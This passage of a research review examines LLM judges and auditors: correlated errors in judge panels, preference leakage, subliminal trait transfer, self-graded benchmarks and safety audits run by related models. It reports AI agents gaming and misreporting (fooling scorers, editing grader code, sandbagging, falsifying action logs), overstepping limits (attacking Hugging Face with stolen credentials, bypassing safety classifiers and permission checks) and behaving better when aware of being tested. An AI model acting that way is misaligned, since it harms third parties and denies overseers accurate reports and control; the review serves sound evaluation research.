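Other studies favour panels. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that a panel of several small models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli notes that they compared the panel with a typical judge rather than the best one.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found that a panel of judges outperformed each of its members. They used seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions at Amazon. The 21 resulting judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but their majority vote matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time. Panels of three judges matched the labels 91.8% of the time when they used three model families, compared with 89.9% when they used one family with three prompts.

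The reference labels weren't fully independent of the panel. The researchers accepted the data generator's label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the products. A judge that correctly dissented in such a case counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, so the effect is limited, but it favours the majority over individual judges.

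These results are compatible with the failures above. A panel equivalent to 2.2 judges is still better than one judge of the same quality, but it does worse than its best member when weaker judges with similar errors outvote that member. Josef Chen tested three-model panels on hard questions. Panels of models with unequal ability scored 10 points lower than their best member on average. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed panel beat three attempts by the best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixed panel and 0.80 between attempts by the same model.

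Choosing the best judge also requires labelled examples from the task. Without them, a developer can't know which judge to trust, but a panel protects against relying on a bad one. A mixed panel also dilutes each judge's preference for its own family, as the five-judge vote diluted GPT-5's leniency towards its own code.

A developer who has some labels can choose panel members by how well they combine. Chao Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two strong but redundant members with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised the panels' effective size by 25% to 56% and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Tieman and Markou selected five-model panels using only their compression measure. These panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other panels of equal ability.

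### Errors that every judge makes

No choice of voting rule reveals a mistake that the whole panel makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in a few lines. Write each judge's score as

score = true quality + that judge's error.

Disagreement between judges shows only the part of their errors that differs, because an error they all share can't be distinguished from true quality in the scores. If every judge gives an extra point for a confident tone, for example, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were a point better. In general, raising the true quality by any amount h and lowering every judge's error by h leaves all the scores unchanged.

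The proof applies to any number of judges and any method that uses only their scores. Ruling out the shared error requires outside information, such as human labels. Using a stronger model as the reference isn't enough, because its own mistakes then look like errors that all the other judges share.

Even with an answer key, pairwise error correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and every pair is wrong together on 8, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.25. Both columns below fit these numbers.

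| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |

The first panel's majority is wrong on 8 questions, and the vote is unanimous every time. The second panel's majority is wrong on 24, but one model always dissents. The first panel is more accurate, but the second gives a human reviewer a chance to find every error. The pairwise figures are identical, so a developer can't use them to tell which panel it has.

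Josef Chen measured how often 67 models that were current in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. The prediction was accurate for two models, but the gap widened as more were added.

A simple model explains why. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is

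π + (1 − π) × αᵐ.

If every model fails on 5% of questions (π), and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (α), then three models all fail on 5.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding models shrinks the share of coincidental joint failures toward zero, but the 5% remains. Any rule that picks one of the models' answers must be wrong on those questions.

Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share, because with enough models and only a few options, at least one will probably guess correctly. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of the questions. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few joint failures and an error in the answer key would count as a failure by every model.

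### Splitting agreement into its parts

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look for shared errors without an answer key. They study false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

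The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The study covered 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so if the model from another family is less accurate, its extra errors can cancel the gain from lower correlation.

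Probes reduced false agreement to 9.1%, from 13.3% for the models' written answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. The second term barely changed, so the probes' errors were no more independent than those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues find shared errors without labels by presenting models with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error, whichever claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

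Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and the check misses the other 4 errors. In the simplest case, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent and would look the same if "larger" were true. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and they prove that unlabelled verdicts can't reveal how often it happens.

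The check therefore works worst on the models that developers would most like to use. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently removes contradictions, which lowers the floor towards zero, but it can leave the false belief in place. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, which had been trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

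To identify the errors that make up the floor, the researchers trained a detector on the models' activations to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. On datasets it had trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better single model. On new datasets, the detector ranked the false claim higher 64% to 66% of the time.

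## Training and testing on labels from a related model

An error that a judge shares with the subject model does more damage when the judge's labels also shape the next model. The bias then repeats in a loop:

1. A model writes answers to a set of prompts, or picks the better of two answers.
2. A student model trains to imitate those answers, or to write more like the preferred ones.
3. A relative of the first model grades the student.
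4. The developer keeps the version with the highest grade, and that version or its grader labels the data for the next round.

Suppose the first model is biased toward answers that end with a confident summary. In a single evaluation, this bias slightly raises some scores. In the loop, the student learns to write such endings, the grader rewards them because it has the same bias, and the next round of data contains more of them. Scores can therefore rise every round without the answers improving.

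### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the bias that builds up over the first three steps. They use the term "preference leakage" for the inflated scores a judge gives a student that learned from the judge or one of its relatives. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that writes the training data. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other (as a fine-tuned copy or a student), or they can belong to the same family.

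In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because that training might have introduced other models' habits. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other on two public benchmarks.

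Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and A(i, j) for the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score is the average of

[W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) and [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i).

If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, so the score is 20%. As in the comparison of four families by Awuni and colleagues, the quality of the answers largely cancels out because both judges evaluate the same answers.

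The table shows the results for Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Judges | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
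| A close relative of the judge | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to circularity. The final student in those rows was not trained on any text the judge had written, yet the judge favoured it almost as much as a student trained directly on the judge's text. The low figure in the last row is harder to interpret because those judges are also the weakest, and a judge that often picks at random will show little leakage however closely it is related to the student.

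The pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), while every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour both students equally and the score would be near zero even if a human reader preferred neither.

On answer pairs that people had already judged, GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from models trained on its outputs, such as Vicuna, more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points.

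Leakage also depends on how the student learns. It fell to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between the student's own answers, and disappeared when the student merely saw four of the models' answers in its prompt. When Dawei Li and colleagues mixed the models' answers with human-written ones, leakage rose with the models' share, and they found no clear threshold below which it vanished.

A judge's preference for its own answers is easier to spot than a preference for its students, the models trained on those answers, because the judge and the author have the same name. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is still called Mistral, and most developers don't disclose where their training data came from. Excluding judges from the Mistral family would still leave GPT-4o on the panel. Judges did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers. The answers do contain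 detectable signs of the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the purpose matched 82.4% of them to the right one of three students.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A careful reader could notice style, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In the standard experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest and ask for its favourite animal. GPT-4.1 nano students named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

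The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. Using different base models isn't a complete safeguard. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between them when the teacher answered a wide range of questions.

Filtering fails because the trait affects which of the permitted numbers the teacher chooses. An owl-loving teacher might continue a list with 412 slightly more often than an ordinary one would, and no single list looks suspicious. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding those positions during training mostly removed the effect, but finding them requires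 knowing how another teacher would have continued the list.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls changes the teacher's activations in roughly the same way as steering would, and that the student learns a similar change because it helps predict the teacher's output. This would explain why the base model matters, since the change that reproduces the teacher's numbers also makes "owl" more likely in a model with the same weights but may do something else in another model. This is also a reason to look for the trait in the student instead of the data, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights alone.

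Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limits.

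But under favourable conditions, students can learn much more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests and removed everything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. Another teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on the teacher's numbers, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

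The students never matched their teachers. The chess student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text. The researchers chose artificial traits that they could measure, so the results don't show that a tendency to deceive would spread this way.

A judge can pass on a trait without writing any training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this with a small student model that wrote lists of numbers or made-up syllables. A copy of the model, instructed or trained to love one animal, scored the lists, and the student was then trained to write lists that scored higher. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a twin whose judge loved a different one. The shifts were small, often changing the relative likelihood of two animal names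 by less than a tenth, and in several of these cases the student still named the same animal. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another family. But judges that liked rude or harsh answers did affect how their students answered questions.

### Tests that models write for themselves

The same loop can run through a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues, whose seven models did better on tests they had written themselves, also propose a repair called Silencer:

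1. The models share their lists of topics, so that no test covers only its author's favourites.
2. They rephrase each other's questions.
3. Each model reviews its answer key after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning.
4. The researchers combine the tests into one, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test, and recalculate the weights until they settle.

The experiment covered many randomly chosen groups of models. The table shows how much higher a model's relative score was on the test it wrote than on a human-written test.

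| | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-written tests | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| With the tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| With the tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, which dilutes each author's advantage. Repairing individual questions helped much less, even though wrong labels were the largest cause of the bias. Reviewing the answer keys raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini.

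Step 4 gives more weight to tests that agree with the majority, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the models writing the tests share. The better evidence for Silencer is that it raised the average correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

A model's bias toward itself grows when it both writes a test and scores it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translated the texts into English. When a separate translation metric scored the translations, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own test than on its rivals' tests. When the model that wrote each test scored them, the difference was 0.55 places. Gemini's advantage roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.24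 to 0.29. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first.

Some of the difference comes from the rival models' own favouritism, but the texts also contributed. Each model repeated its own phrases even across different topics, and Gemini's texts often degenerated into repetition, which Gemini translated better than its rivals did. Choosing a more varied set of texts only partly reduced the bias.

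### Search engines scored by their own ranking model

Evaluation of a search system becomes circular when the system sorts documents with the same model that later grades the results. Dietz and colleagues found that this inflated scores and put more systems in the wrong order. For the 60 best systems as submitted, grades from the AI grader Umbrela and from human assessors differed on which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs. After Umbrela had re-sorted every system's results, they differed for 18%.

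Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems, which corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of pairs. The evaluation was therefore less reliable for comparing the best systems, which is what researchers usually want to do.

This simulation is an extreme case, because the same grades were used for sorting and scoring. One system in the actual competition had a language-model evaluator built in, and Umbrela gave it 0.81 while human assessors gave it 0.63. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) observes that many studies warn about circularity in search but few have tested for it.

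### When a second family makes the same error

Scores in a closed loop can be distorted for reasons other than the model's relationship to itself. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey replies, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5, and then rate them. As an independent check, an embedding model matched each reply to the most similar of five sample statements. GPT-4o also rated the replies, to test whether Claude's ratings depended on having written them.

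| Rater | Exact match with intended rating | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embedding model | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Claude and GPT-4o made nearly the same pattern of errors. Their errors were clustered, and their ratings tended to be too low. The two models gave identical ratings to 86% of the replies. Self-rating explains at most Claude's slightly stronger tendency to rate too low, so replacing Claude with a judge from another company would have changed little.

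The narrow spread isn't necessarily a fault, since a more accurate rater makes smaller errors. The downward lean may not be a fault either, because the ratings were compared with the ones Claude had aimed for. If Claude wrote a lukewarm reply when asked for a 4, a rating of 3 was correct. Human ratings of the same replies would settle this.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Some training methods are deliberately circular. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its answers according to written principles, and further training then uses a model's choices between answers as feedback. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also supplies the reward.

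Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a loop on school mathematics, where they could check the model's verdicts against the true answers. A small Qwen model solved a problem, then estimated the probability that its solution was correct. Higher estimates earned higher rewards. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when rewards were based on the true answers. The gain was real, but its speed suggests that the model mostly learned to use an ability it already had.

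With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications and repeat its final answer, which led it to approve wrong solutions. Adding judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that got most of the judges to approve its answers.

Giving the judge correct answers worked much better. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and even 1% was enough to prevent most of the decline. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy from Alibaba's Qwen team. After a model learned to raise its score by praising its own output, the team based part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise can't influence.

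An outside test can detect damage from training only if it covers the abilities that were damaged. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained with judges that were deliberately biased toward self-praise or certain words. These models got worse at the tasks they had trained on, but some models' scores barely fell on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that is also graded by a language model.

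## Safety audits run by the audited model's family

A safety audit looks for conduct that the developer didn't intend, such as cheating, breaking into other systems or hiding evidence. Auditors usually have no answer key, and the records can be far too long for people to read, so they give much of the reading to another model, often one from the same developer. If that model applies the same standards of acceptable conduct as the audited model, it may report serious misconduct as minor or not report it.

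### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them did so, mostly to look for ways to fool the scoring software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the scoring software worked.

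OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but working for METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

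The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Sol agents often managed hierarchies of other Sol agents, and together they wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had since shut down, and the rest were copies of Sol. Sol was therefore reading mostly a related model's transcripts and sometimes its own. OpenAI withheld details of the internal model's training, so it is unclear how closely the two models are related.

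### The errors in Sol's analysis

Some of Sol's errors had no obvious connection to its relationship with the subject. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another confabulated differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also had trouble finding tampering. It found clear evidence in 96 transcripts that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but the investigators found several cases it had missed. Sol estimated that at least 20% of agents had merely shown an interest in tampering, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

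Wijk and colleagues also noticed a bias in Sol's descriptions, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review without questioning it. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) in a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

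The investigators then had a second Sol agent review the same episode. It was more lenient and suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too. But the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, so their approval did not excuse the change.

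This leniency affects one of the investigation's main findings. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The summary's typical example of the most severe cases is a malicious pull request with a misleading description, apparently the same one that Sol read leniently. The finding came from a sweep of the transcripts, and Sol presumably did the reading. If Sol was as generous with other deceptions, the sweep missed some of them. Wijk and colleagues suspect that Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the bias may not always make them look harmless.

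The cause could be the family relationship, or it could be that any model takes on an agent's assumptions after reading enough of its reasoning. In Anthropic's incident review, the monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which points to the second explanation. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would help distinguish between the two. That might be hard to arrange, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and would probably be reluctant to send all of it to a competitor's servers.

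The investigators had no protection against an analyst that lied. In the incident, copies of Sol had joined other agents in activity they knew was off limits, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about it might encourage the analysts to side with the agents. They did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have caught it if it had lied. Repeating an analysis would not help much, because a deceptive analyst could tell the same lie each time.

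### The case for using Sol anyway

Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time. A rough calculation supports them. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them. At the rate limit OpenAI had set by the last visit, 400 million tokens a minute, Sol could process the same text in under four minutes.

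The investigators also think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But nobody had that much time. Realistically, people could have read only a small sample, and they might have missed how hundreds of agents had coordinated.

Some checks on the evidence didn't depend on Sol's judgment of the agents. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that posted each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which the investigators used to test their reconstructed timeline. These checks show that the evidence was nearly complete and in roughly the right order, but not that Sol interpreted it correctly.

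*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first search, which relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

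Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but the search could still have missed many incidents. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four may also be easier to find than most, because earlier searches had already found them.

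### How an automated audit works

Before a release, developers also put a model into invented situations to see what it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls its automated behavioural audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, gives the procedure:

1. The starting material is about 1,150 handwritten descriptions of scenarios.
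2. An investigator model acts these out with the subject in 2,300 sessions, an average of two per scenario. It can write the subject's instructions, play the user, invent the results of the subject's tools, write the beginning of the subject's replies, and rewind a conversation to try something else.
3. A separate judge model scores the subject's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, which cover safety, honesty and character, among other things.

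According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), the audit of Opus 5.5 had roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic has also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

Anthropic has used Claude models in similar roles elsewhere. For example, Sonnet 4.6 audited the model with a planted objective, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

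An investigator related to the subject may share its blind spots, so it may never think of the request that would expose a fault. No judge, related or not, can score behaviour that never occurs. Repeating the session may not help. Suppose one session has a 40% chance of exposing a certain fault. If the misses are independent, two sessions raise the chance to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. But if the misses come from a blind spot that the investigator always has, the second session fails wherever the first did, and the chance stays at 40%. Handwritten scenarios reduce this risk because people choose the situations, and scenarios based on real incidents reduce it further because the misconduct has already happened once.

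The audit does not always favour the newest model. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof.

Comparisons between Claude models are more reliable than the scores themselves. A judge that is half a point too lenient with every Claude model still ranks them correctly. The leniency doesn't cancel out when Anthropic compares Claude with another company's model or decides whether Claude's behaviour is good enough for release. Even among Claude models, it cancels out only if the judge is equally lenient with its close and distant relatives.

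### A test for favouritism

According to *Section 4b* of the summary about Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude judges scored transcripts higher when told that Claude had written the text. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

This is good evidence that the name "Claude" has little effect on the stronger judges. But such labels also made little difference to the models Khullar and colleagues tested, which were still lenient towards their own earlier turns. Varying the label also can't reveal an error that the judge shares with the audited model, such as a belief that a certain shortcut is harmless. Testing for that requires human-labelled transcripts or a second judge with different errors.

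### Evidence from outside the audit

The Mythos 5.1 card also includes evidence from outside staged scenarios. Monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic found rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, the detected cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, though the true rate could be higher because monitoring may have missed some. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated this as low in severity.

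The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The ability would matter to any judge that relies on the model's written reasoning, whether or not the judge comes from the same family.

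Mythos 5, a Claude model, also criticised a draft of the safety findings on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a similar review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. Such a review can find contradictions and omissions in the text, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying tests found everything, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the models that ran them. METR staff reviewed part of the same report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked solely from Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review, though it made no redactions.

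### When the subject recognises the test

Even a perfect judge will score the audited model too highly if the model recognises a staged scenario and behaves better because of it. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

Anthropic reported that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema explains, an investigator reads the model's internals and a judge rates the result. A score of 1 means the investigator's readings show no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

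In November 2026, cheema argued that the card's confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour or in which direction. On a plain reading, the 43% means that awareness influenced a choice in nearly half of the audit, but a reader can't tell from it whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been.

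The two gaps compound each other. Let w be the share of transcripts in which the model is aware of the test, r its rate of misbehaviour when unaware, and k the fraction of that misbehaviour that remains when it is aware. The audit then observes

observed rate = r × [1 − w × (1 − k)].

With w at 43%, the result depends heavily on k. If awareness removes all misbehaviour (k = 0), the rate in real use is 1.75 times the audited rate. If it removes half (k = 0.5), the factor is 1.27. If k is above 1, perhaps because the model treats the scenario as a game and plays along, the audit overstates the problem. The factor could be as high as 5 if w is wrong because the model was aware in 80% of transcripts and the readings missed half of those. The formula assumes that scenarios the model recognises are otherwise as likely to elicit misbehaviour as those it doesn't.

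Earlier figures don't show how quickly awareness is growing. *Evaluation Awareness*, also about Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, but this counts every such transcript, whether or not the thought affected a choice. Mythos Preview also commented in writing on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in the model's reasoning.

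Researchers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness, which gives the kind of estimate cheema asks for. In a passage from the Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour in the audit then rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator.

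An outside test suggests that the effect has grown. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

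These results are tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and tested the added line in only one environment, but they can illustrate the formula above. If k is 53/57 for the older model and 7/34 for the newer one, and we use each model's own rate of awareness, the audit would understate the older model's misbehaviour by a factor of 1.03 and the newer one's by a factor of 1.52. The newer model could therefore look better in the audit even if it behaves no better in use.

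None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the same card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. The criticism is about how much the audit can support that conclusion.

### AI auditors tested on human-labelled logs

To measure how well AI auditors detect misconduct, researchers need logs in which people have already identified it. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label logs from leading models working on its benchmarks. A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave these logs to two of the auditors METR had originally tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

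The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and changed that code so that every solution would pass. All the auditors classified this as reward hacking, as did the human reviewers.

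In that case, o3's reasoning described the trick, which makes detection easier. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage a task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so the 80% may not hold for a model that sandbags without being told to.

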